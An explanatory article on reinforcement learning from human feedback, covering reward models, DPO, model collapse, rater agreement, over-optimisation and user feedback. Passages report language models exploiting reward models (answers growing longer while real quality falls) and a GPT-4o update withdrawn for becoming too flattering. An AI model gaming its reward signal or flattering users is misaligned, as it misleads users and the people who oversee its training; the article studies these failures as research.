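# Human feedback as a training signal for language models, and whether it keeps them anchored to human-produced data

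## What is human feedback, and where does it enter training?

Human feedback means people's judgements of a language model's answers. A language model generates text one small piece at a time. Developers train it in two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. The result is called the base model. All later training is called post-training, and human feedback enters there. People compare the model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The best-known procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude and Meta for Llama.

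Human feedback also comes up in a debate about training data. Language models write a growing share of the text on the web, and training on such text degrades later models under some conditions. Feedback comes from people, so it might keep models tied to what people write and think, depending on what a person contributes when giving it.

### One prompt through the stages

In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives two models the same unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, supplies the right name but then adds the governor of Florida, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties and a remark about the calendar of 2009. This is a reasonable prediction of web text but a poor answer, because pretraining alone does not teach a model to treat a prompt as a question.

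The next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The training objective is still to predict the next piece of text, but each example is now a request followed by a good response. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, this step used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired contractors (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). After this step, the model answers the question about the president and stops.

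However, the model does not give the same answer every time, because it draws each piece of text at random from a set of probabilities. Suppose it produces two answers, one with only the name and one that adds the dates of the two terms in office. A rater (a person who judges a model's answers) reads both and picks the longer one. This choice is a comparison, the basic unit of human feedback. Developers could ask for marks out of ten instead, but *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that people struggled to give consistent numbers and that comparisons were almost as useful. Raters can also rank several answers at once. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine contains 36 comparisons.

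People cannot judge every answer that the model writes during training. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million sampled answers but used only 5,000 human comparisons for their simplest tasks. Developers therefore train a reward model to score answers in place of people. They usually take a copy of a language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and train it on the comparisons until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The reward model can then score answers that no rater has seen.

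In the final step, the language model answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's developers used 31,000 prompts and no human labels in this step. Lambert's second model, Tülu 3 405B, went through a longer version of this post-training. It answers the prompt about 2006 in two sentences that give the name and the dates of both terms.

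### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the longer answer about the president scores 1 point more than the shorter one, the chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

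Developers train the reward model to produce scores that make the human raters' choices likely. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower.

Scores on this scale are meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so developers have to set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the answers their contractors had written averaged zero. A high score therefore indicates that raters would usually choose this answer over others, but all of the answers could still be bad. The formula also assumes that one score per answer can explain every rater's choices, so it treats differences in taste between raters as noise.

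With a reward model in place, RLHF looks for the language model that does best on this objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y an answer, and r(x, y) the reward model's score. π is the model in training, and π₀ is the starting model, normally the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. E is the average over prompts and over the answers that π writes. The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model's answer probabilities move away from those of the starting model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over answers from π. If training has made an answer four times as probable as it was, that logarithm is about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the penalty then lowers the answer's score by about 0.14 points. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to raise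 the score.

The penalty is used because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those that raters compared. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) adds that the penalty also discourages the model from settling on a single kind of output. For Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also helped define the task. Their raters judged only the style of a text, and the developers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

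The KL penalty measures the model's distance from the starting model, so it ties the model to human writing only indirectly, through what the starting model learned from that writing. Ouyang and colleagues added a more direct tie by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on pretraining text into reinforcement learning. They did this because RLHF alone had lowered the model's results on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French.

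Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective as RLHF but doesn't need a separate reward model. For a given reward and a given β, there is an exact formula for the best language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, rearrange this formula to express the reward in terms of that model. An answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the best model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. The probability of each human choice can then be written in terms of the language model's own probabilities, and developers can fit the model directly to the comparisons. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred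 answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, the ideal result is the same as for RLHF. In practice, standard DPO trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF scores new answers as the model changes.

### Where the method came from

RLHF began with video games and simulated robots. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, wanted to train systems on tasks whose rewards were hard to write down. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. But when the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start of training,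 a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score them, which led to extremely long volleys. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback throughout training.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained language model in 2019. They used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and asked raters to choose the best of four continuations. Five thousand choices were enough to shift its style towards cheerful or vividly descriptive prose. Summarising was harder, and with 60,000 choices the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences from its source. Raters may have favoured this because they checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. In response, Stiennon and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters in 2020, training them, monitoring their work and answering their questions in a shared chat room.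 They collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues extended reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from single tasks to general instructions. About 40 contractors supplied the example answers and rankings, and most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method. Lambert describes RLHF as now only one part of post-training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this newer kind of reinforcement learning, an automatic check, such as running code, replaces the reward model.

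### Model collapse

Meanwhile, other researchers asked what would happen to pretraining once machine-written text had filled the web. The best-known answer comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024). The paper defines model collapse as a process in which each generation's output enters the next generation's training set, causing later models to misrepresent the original data. Models first lose the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. Later, they converge on output that has little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

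The main cause is sampling. Suppose one in ten thousand of the original texts contains a certain kind of sentence, and a model generates five thousand texts for its successor. The expected number of texts containing that kind of sentence is one half, so it may well be missing altogether. If it is, a successor trained only on those texts cannot recover it. Over many generations, more rare cases disappear, even if each model fits its data perfectly. Imperfect fitting adds further errors.

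Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, with text from Wikipedia. They trained the first generation on the real text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that, and so on. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on architecture, but by the ninth generation the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

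The set-up was harsh in at least two ways. The models generated text with a search method that favours the most probable continuations, which makes rare cases less likely to appear. More importantly, each round discarded most or all of the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) had already challenged the assumption that old data is discarded in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, a response to an earlier version of the work. They trained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, over several generations. The models got steadily worse when each new dataset replaced the old one, but error on held-out text stayed level or fell when the new data was added to the old.

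They also proved a version of this result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the expected error after n generations is a constant times n. If data accumulate, it is the same constant times 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², a sum that never exceeds about 1.64. After ten generations the multipliers are 10 and 1.55. Accumulation limits the error because the tenth generation's data make up only a tenth of the total, so the squared error from their noise shrinks to a hundredth. The larger quantity of data does not explain the effect by itself, since quality still declined, though more slowly, in a control experiment where the datasets grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's output.

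This is good, though limited, evidence that discarding the original data causes the decline. With image models, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The "real" text in the language experiment was TinyStories, a set of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written. The experiment therefore shows the value of keeping a fixed body of reference data, but not that a human has to write it.

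The Decoder's *AI data isn't destroying AI models after all, researchers say* reports that Schaeffer repeated the objection after the paper by Shumailov and colleagues appeared in *Nature*, adding that even the run that kept 10% of the original text replaced the other 90%. Researchers still disagree about how much human data is enough. Caswell (2026), in *The internet is full of AI slop*, reports a study in which tiny amounts of real human data may prevent collapse, while *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that more is needed than earlier work implied. Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Position* (2025) notes that researchers define model collapse differently, so the same results can count as collapse under one definition but not another.

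According to The AI Downside's blog post *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship in more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's launch. A developer who collects such pages collects model output too, even unintentionally.

In the experiments above, models collapse when each one trains on the previous model's output and nobody selects what to keep. Human feedback looked like a possible safeguard because people do select in practice. Users publish the outputs they like and discard the rest, and developers can keep only those that raters approve. Gerstgrasser and colleagues listed this kind of human filtering, "as done in RLHF", among the questions they left open. Some later theoretical results are encouraging, though *SynthSentry* (2026) lists them with the condition that the selection is reliable. There is also practical evidence that selection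 matters. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on programming solutions that the model itself had written, and kept only those that passed automatic checks. The Decoder reports that without the checks, training the largest model on its own output did not help and could make it worse. But those checks were run by a program rather than by people, on a task with right and wrong answers.

### Two meanings of "anchored"

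Whether human feedback keeps a model anchored to human-produced data depends on what the feedback contains. In a typical comparison, the model writes both answers and a person only chooses between them, so the feedback is human judgement about machine-written text. RLHF then makes some of the model's own sentences more probable. A developer could collect a million such comparisons without adding one human-written sentence to the training data.

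There are exceptions in which human words enter training, though they come from something other than the rater's choice. Stiennon and colleagues included summaries by the original Reddit users among the texts that raters compared. People may also write the example answers for supervised fine-tuning, as they did for InstructGPT, although the roughly one million examples for Tülu 3 came mainly from other models. Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in pretraining text, which lets earlier, mostly human writing keep influencing the model.

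A claim that feedback keeps a model "anchored" can mean two things. Anchoring to human text means that the model's output stays close to the range of what people write, including rare words, minority views and odd styles. One could test this by comparing samples of model output and human writing. Anchoring to human judgement means that people can still correct the model's behaviour by approving or rejecting what it does. The test is whether the behaviour changes in the right direction when people object to it.

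A model can match human text without following human judgement, or the reverse. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model with perfect fidelity to human text would repeat it about half the time, but most raters who knew the facts would want the model to recognise the misconception without asserting it. Correcting this moves the model away from what people write and towards what they approve. Raters might also consistently prefer one polished style of answering, and a model trained on their feedback would then write in a much narrower style than people do, while still responding to human judgement at every step.

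For the second kind of anchoring, it also matters whose judgement is used. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general. The comparisons behind InstructGPT came from a team of about 40 people, far fewer than wrote the text that a base model learns from.

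## How much human judgement reaches the model, and how is it renewed?

A rater choosing between two answers provides at most one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Rater mistakes reduce that amount. One can use this to estimate the total human judgement a model receives and compare it with the model's pretraining text.

### An information budget

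The following calculation is the author's own and uses published counts and agreement rates. Suppose that most people would prefer one of the two answers, that each rater picks it with probability p, and that raters make mistakes independently. Two raters agree if both pick that answer or both miss it, which has probability p² + (1 − p)². In several studies of language models, raters agree about 73% of the time. This gives p = 0.839, so each rater is right about 84% of the time. The information in one label is then

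1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p) ≈ 0.36 bits

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for the chat version of the model. At 0.36 bits each, they carry about 515,000 bits, or 64 kilobytes, the size of about 11,000 words of plain English. The base model had learned from 2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. Even at a low estimate of one bit per token, pretraining supplied about four million times as much information as the raters' choices.

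| Input to Llama 2's chat model | Amount | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Choices between two answers | 1.4 million choices | about 0.5 million bits |
| Prompts that raters wrote | about 45 million tokens | 45 million bits, at one bit per token |
| Pretraining text | 2 trillion tokens | 2 trillion bits, at one bit per token |

The figure of 0.36 bits depends on how disagreement is spread across the pairs. If raters always agreed on 46% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, agreement would still be 73%, but the average would be 0.46 bits. Meta's raters also marked how strongly they preferred an answer, on four levels. That allows eight outcomes, or at most three bits per comparison, and even at that limit all the comparisons would total only about half a megabyte.

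This budget covers only the labels. Human judgement also reaches the model through the prompts and example answers that people write. Meta's raters wrote their own prompts, averaging 31 tokens, and hired writers supplied 27,540 examples for supervised fine-tuning. The prompts determine which topics the model practises, but Meta left them out of the objective in supervised fine-tuning, so the model learned to answer the prompts rather than imitate their writing.

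Half a million bits are too few to teach a model English or much about the world, but they can change its behaviour a great deal, probably because they select among ways of answering that the model has already learned.

### Why raters disagree

Agreement between raters varies with the task and with who is rating. Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, reports 70% agreement on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found only about 63% agreement between researchers at the AI company Anthropic and the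 raters it hired. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their hired raters only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

Labels also carry less information when the comparisons are harder. In the summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, with the least skilled raters, to about 85% on the easiest. On the assumptions above, a label carries 0.23 bits at 65% agreement and 0.59 bits at 85%.

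Some disagreement arises because raters overlook things. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reports that the researchers on that project agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but about 95% when they discussed the comparisons. Discussion can also push people to conform, so 95% may overstate how far their own preferences matched. Pooling raters' choices gives a better test of the information budget. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three raters, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. It would have risen to about 78% if the raters' mistakes were independent, and not at all if they had chosen at random on the hard pairs. The assumption behind the 0.36 bits is therefore reasonable, at least for these summaries.

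Other disagreements look more like differences in taste. In one example from Gooding and Mansoor, 22 votes on two summaries of a post about a road trip split 11 to 11. On another pair, all 22 votes went to the same summary. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each, and the most accurate was trained on a mixture of disputed and undisputed comparisons. The model trained only on the most disputed comparisons did clearly worst. Undisputed comparisons alone were not the best training data either, which they attribute to easy comparisons teaching mainly superficial differences. A developer who discards every disputed comparison therefore loses useful judgement as well as noise.

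### How a few judgements cover many answers

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores answers in place of the raters. Each Llama 2 run had 200 to 400 steps with 512 answers per step, so the reward models scored about 100,000 to 200,000 new answers.

Meta started its reward models from copies of the chat model so that they had the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might give high scores to false statements. Because the copied model can already recognize a clear explanation or a correct date, the comparisons only need to adjust how much weight it gives such features.

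Some of the raters' judgement is lost before it reaches the language model. On comparisons held back from training, Meta's reward model for helpfulness predicted the rater's choice 63% of the time. Its accuracy was 81% when the rater had called one answer significantly better and 55% when the rater saw almost no difference. Some of the error is unavoidable, because raters themselves agree less on close pairs.

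The larger problem is that the reward model becomes outdated. It learns from answers that the language model wrote at one point in training, and reinforcement learning then changes how the language model writes. Suppose the longer answer was usually better in the raters' comparisons. The reward model learns to reward length, so the language model's answers grow until they are far longer than anything the raters saw. The reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores even after the extra length stops helping the reader.

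### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when the reward model's score rises while real quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking real quality throughout training would have required many human labels, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which served as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a smaller reward model and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

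They compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller reward model's score continued to rise. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas describe the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

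reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n score peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers, and the gain has disappeared at d = 4. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

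Gao and colleagues distinguish two main causes. The first is random error in the reward model's scores. Choosing the highest-scoring answers partly selects those whose scores are too high by chance, so the real gain is smaller than predicted, but if the errors are well-behaved, quality does not fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, which is that some answers are unlike those in the reward model's training data.

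Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once brought no improvement, while using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. The KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and it did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

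Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with a typical error half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

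The 2022 experiments did not yield a clean rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The formula comes from the problem of picking the best of N answers. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best one's expected advantage over the average grows roughly with the square root of log N. A set of M comparisons contains information about at most 2M answers, and a divergence of K allows a choice among roughly e^K, so the smaller of these numbers limits N. Too little divergence wastes some of the comparisons, and too much risks over-optimisation.

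Returns therefore diminish very quickly. According to the bare formula, doubling Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would raise the limit by only about 2.4%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain when the labels had no noise. The fit was slightly worse when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), so the exact shape is uncertain. Growth in proportion to M, or even √M, fitted much worse.

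Both studies use a large reward model in place of human raters. They measure how much of a fixed standard survives training, and they leave out any gap between what raters choose and what people want. The 2026 theory also assumes the developer picks the pairs in advance, but in practice developers can choose new pairs as the model changes.

### Repeated rounds of collection

Developers keep a reward model current by asking raters to compare answers from the newest version of the language model. Bai and colleagues did this at Anthropic in roughly weekly rounds over about five weeks. Raters chatted with the model, chose between two replies at each turn, and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. The researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models on the combined data, used those reward models to train a new language model, and gave it to the raters.

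They also tested whether fresh comparisons train a better model than old ones. They trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons of answers from an early model without RLHF. They trained a second on the same number, of which a third compared answers from that early model, a third compared answers that a reward model had selected, and a third came from the weekly rounds. Raters clearly preferred the second model. The datasets were the same size and the training settings were identical, so the amount of data does not explain the difference. Better raters might explain part of it, since Bai and colleagues believe that the quality of their workforce improved during the project.

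Meta collected its comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 weekly batches. The first contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and Meta trained five successive RLHF versions during that time. According to *Llama 2*, Meta kept collecting new comparisons because a reward model quickly loses accuracy on a new model's answers unless it has learned from examples of them.

Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of such rounds from their formula. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is higher by

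β · d · log k

Going from one round to two therefore adds as much as going from seven to fourteen. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested. It also implies that new rounds help only with unfamiliar answers, because each new reward model has its own random errors.

Human judgement becomes harder to renew as the model improves. Over Meta's 14 batches, the share of pairs in which raters saw almost no difference rose sharply. Bai and colleagues found that their final reward model predicted 74% of choices between answers from the early model, but only 67% of choices from the weekly rounds. Each new comparison probably carries less information than earlier ones, although it concerns the answers that matter most for the next step of training.

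A new round can also make the model lose some of what it learned in earlier ones. Meta trained its first few versions partly by having the latest model write several answers to each prompt and training on the one with the highest reward score. The third version learned only from the second version's answers, and it became worse at writing rhymes. Meta corrected this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions. Keeping older data instead of replacing it also helped in the experiments on model collapse.

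Collection is also slow and expensive. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF textbook, describes a typical small contract with a data company, worth about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks. Developers throw away more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality, and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If it does not, they may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model they no longer trust. Lambert adds that developers widely assume the compared answers should come from the current model or a closely related one, but that little published work documents this need.

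### Checking and paying raters

Fresh comparisons are useful only if raters read the answers. Ouyang and colleagues relied on a screening test, training and detailed written instructions. Stiennon and colleagues paid raters by the hour rather than per comparison. Bai and colleagues judged raters mainly by the quality of their conversations with the model, expecting that people who write well also judge well. At one stage, about 20 people had supplied around 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues found it easier to reward careful work on a platform that pays by the hour, but raters on a platform that pays per task worked faster and supplied most of the comparisons.

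Checking raters' choices is difficult because many comparisons have no correct answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many choices an expert would have to inspect to tell a careful rater from one who sometimes guesses. For three of the four datasets examined, the number was between 100 and 500 per rater, even under optimistic assumptions. A rater might produce 1,000 choices a week, so the expert would have to redo a large part of the work. If the developer hired the expert as a rater instead, someone would still have to check the expert's choices.

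One proposal is to show raters some of the same pairs twice. A rater who guesses will repeat their own earlier choice half the time. If a careful rater repeats it 95% of the time, someone who is careful on 80% of the pairs and guesses on the rest will repeat it 86% of the time. Unlike an expert check, this test does not penalise a rater for having unusual preferences.

Liu and colleagues also compared two kinds of bonus, one that pays a fixed sum to raters who pass a threshold and one that rises steadily with measured quality. As the number of checks grows, both approach the result a developer could get by observing effort directly, but the rising bonus does so faster. Quadrupling the checks cuts its shortfall to about a quarter, and the threshold bonus's shortfall to slightly less than half.

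However, consistency is evidence of attention, not of good judgement. A rater who always picks the longer answer would pass the repeat test, and so might one who hands the questions to a chatbot. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying is not helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with broken web links. High agreement between raters does not rule out errors either, because several raters can make the same mistake.

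### Feedback from users

Developers can also collect judgements from a model's everyday users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, which produces an ordinary comparison. Many services also have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumb rates a single answer, so it does not fit the usual formula for pairs, but other training methods can use it. OpenAI used thumbs as one reward signal for a 2025 update of GPT-4o, then withdrew the update because the model had become too flattering. Some companies use clicks only to evaluate models, while others also train on them. Users also edit answers. An edit is more informative than a click because it shows which part was wrong and contains words that a person wrote. Lambert notes that written feedback gives a richer signal but is more complicated to collect, and that developers have explored it less.

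User feedback renews itself because it always concerns the models people currently use. It also covers subjects that hired raters may not understand. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But nobody pays users to choose carefully, and the developer cannot easily ask them the same question twice. The person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, which some researchers would avoid with hired raters because it may reward agreement with the user. Even an attentive user may have little basis for choosing. Lambert shows an example in which a user had to choose between two ChatGPT answers with almost the same content.

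Cai and Li propose a way to find careless users. The service shows each user pairs of answers, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and records how often the user chooses the stronger model's answer. If attentive users choose it 74% of the time, a user who pays attention to only a fifth of the pairs will choose it about 55% of the time. Over 50 pairs, that is an expected 37 times for an attentive user and 27 for the careless one. An algorithm estimates each user's attentiveness from this record, and the developer drops the users with the lowest estimates.

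In their main experiments, Cai and Li dropped the least attentive fifth of 400 users and trained a model with DPO on the remaining choices. In one test, the trained model's answers beat the starting model's 64% of the time, compared with 58% without the filter. Across four such tests, the filter added between 1 and 6 percentage points. It did not help when both answers came from the same model, because attentive and careless users then had the same record.

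The users in these experiments were simulated, with a reward model making the attentive choices and the careless ones made at random, so the results do not show how noisy real users are. The method also assumes that attentive users all prefer the stronger model equally often. A real user might prefer the weaker model's answers because they are shorter or plainer, and the filter would then treat a sincere preference as carelessness. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users to reduce this problem, but the developer must know in advance which differences in taste to expect.

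## Does human feedback make a model's answers better?

Raters usually prefer the answers of a model trained on human feedback, often by a wide margin. But "better" can also mean that an answer contains fewer errors or helps someone finish a task. Raters may prefer a confident, well-organised answer about tax rules even if it gives the wrong deadline, and a correct answer may be too vague to help anyone fill in the form. Most of the evidence concerns what raters prefer, with less on accuracy and very little on usefulness.

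### What raters prefer

The first strong result came from summaries. Stiennon and colleagues trained models to imitate Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, then trained some of them further on human comparisons of summaries. Hired raters compared each model's summary with the Reddit user's summary of the same post. They preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters 61% of the time, and those of an imitation-only model ten times that size only 43% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the smaller model would win about 67% of direct comparisons with the larger one.

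A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did better still, winning about 70% of the time. Raters also scored summaries out of seven, and gave this model's summaries full marks 45% of the time, compared with 20% for those of the supervised model of the same size and 23% for those of the Reddit users. The model improved most in how much of a post's important information its summaries covered.

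Beating human-written summaries is limited evidence of quality, because the people who wrote them were not trying to satisfy these raters. Human-written summaries can also be poor. In the same project, raters gave the highlights published with news articles an average of 5.5 out of seven, and gave the articles' first three sentences 6.2. The researchers examined 20 cases in which raters had strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13 cases the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 the highlights contained information not in the article. The comparison with supervised models is therefore more informative.

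In the news test, the gain also carried over to a new kind of text. Without any training on news summaries, the larger feedback-trained model scored 5.25, against 4.41 for its supervised counterpart. A model fine-tuned on news summaries scored 5.4, and its summaries were about 70% longer.

Ouyang and colleagues found a similar pattern with general instructions. They tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters but was not trained on human feedback. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model, which is the same size as GPT-3, in 85% of comparisons with GPT-3.

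GPT-3 is a weak baseline, however, because it is a base model and often fails to treat a prompt as a request. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for an introductory text that would make GPT-3 follow instructions. GPT-3 lost 71% of comparisons with InstructGPT when the better text was placed before every prompt, down from 85% without it. A more useful baseline is the version of the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, which InstructGPT beat in about 73% of comparisons.

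Most of the raters in these tests had also supplied the training data, so they might have been rewarding their own tastes. To check this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied none, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also trained reward models on the choices of four fifths of their raters and tested them on the remaining fifth. The models predicted the choices of these held-out raters 69.6% of the time, slightly below the 72.4% for raters whose choices were used in training. The preference is therefore not limited to a few individuals, although both groups were hired through the same companies.

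### Written comments instead of choices

A rater can also explain what is wrong with an answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a model could learn from such explanations. InstructGPT summarised 100 Reddit posts, and the researchers wrote a comment on each summary. InstructGPT then used the comment to write 20 revisions of each summary, and a program picked the revision closest in meaning to the comment. The researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model to imitate the 100 chosen revisions.

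People preferred the new model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51% of the time, with ties counted as half. Stiennon and colleagues had used about 65,000 comparisons, but with much smaller models, so the two results do not show how many comparisons a comment is worth. In principle, a comment can carry far more information than a comparison. At one bit per token, a 30-token comment would carry as much as about 80 comparisons at 0.36 bits each.

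But most of the improvement came from imitating InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had already trained on human feedback, rather than from the comments. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 won only 19% of its comparisons with the Reddit users. After fine-tuning on InstructGPT's first drafts, which involved no comments, it won 44%, a gain of 25 of the 32 percentage points. The comments added the other seven, but those could be chance, because with only 100 test posts each win rate has a standard error of four or five points.

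The revisions provide clearer evidence that the comments helped. People preferred the revisions to the first drafts 67% of the time, with a standard error of about three percentage points. The revisions incorporated points from the comments 72% of the time, compared with 15% when InstructGPT revised its drafts without seeing the comments.

### What developers chose to pay for

Large developers kept buying comparisons after these early studies. In 2024 the AI newsletter Interconnects estimated that Meta had probably spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data for a single model. Meta used six rounds of preference data to train Llama 3.1. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment work on Llama 3, said he would spend his whole alignment data budget on preferences rather than more example answers.

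These people had seen unpublished results, so their testimony deserves some weight. But Scialom also said that RLHF was cheaper and easier than collecting example answers, which is a reason to pay people to compare answers even if the model's answers end up no better. By then models could also write many of the example answers themselves, so human writers had less to add.

### How much of the gain is length?

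Raters tend to like longer answers. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found that quality ratings rose with length until answers became repetitive. Models trained on feedback often write longer answers, so raters might prefer those answers for their length alone.

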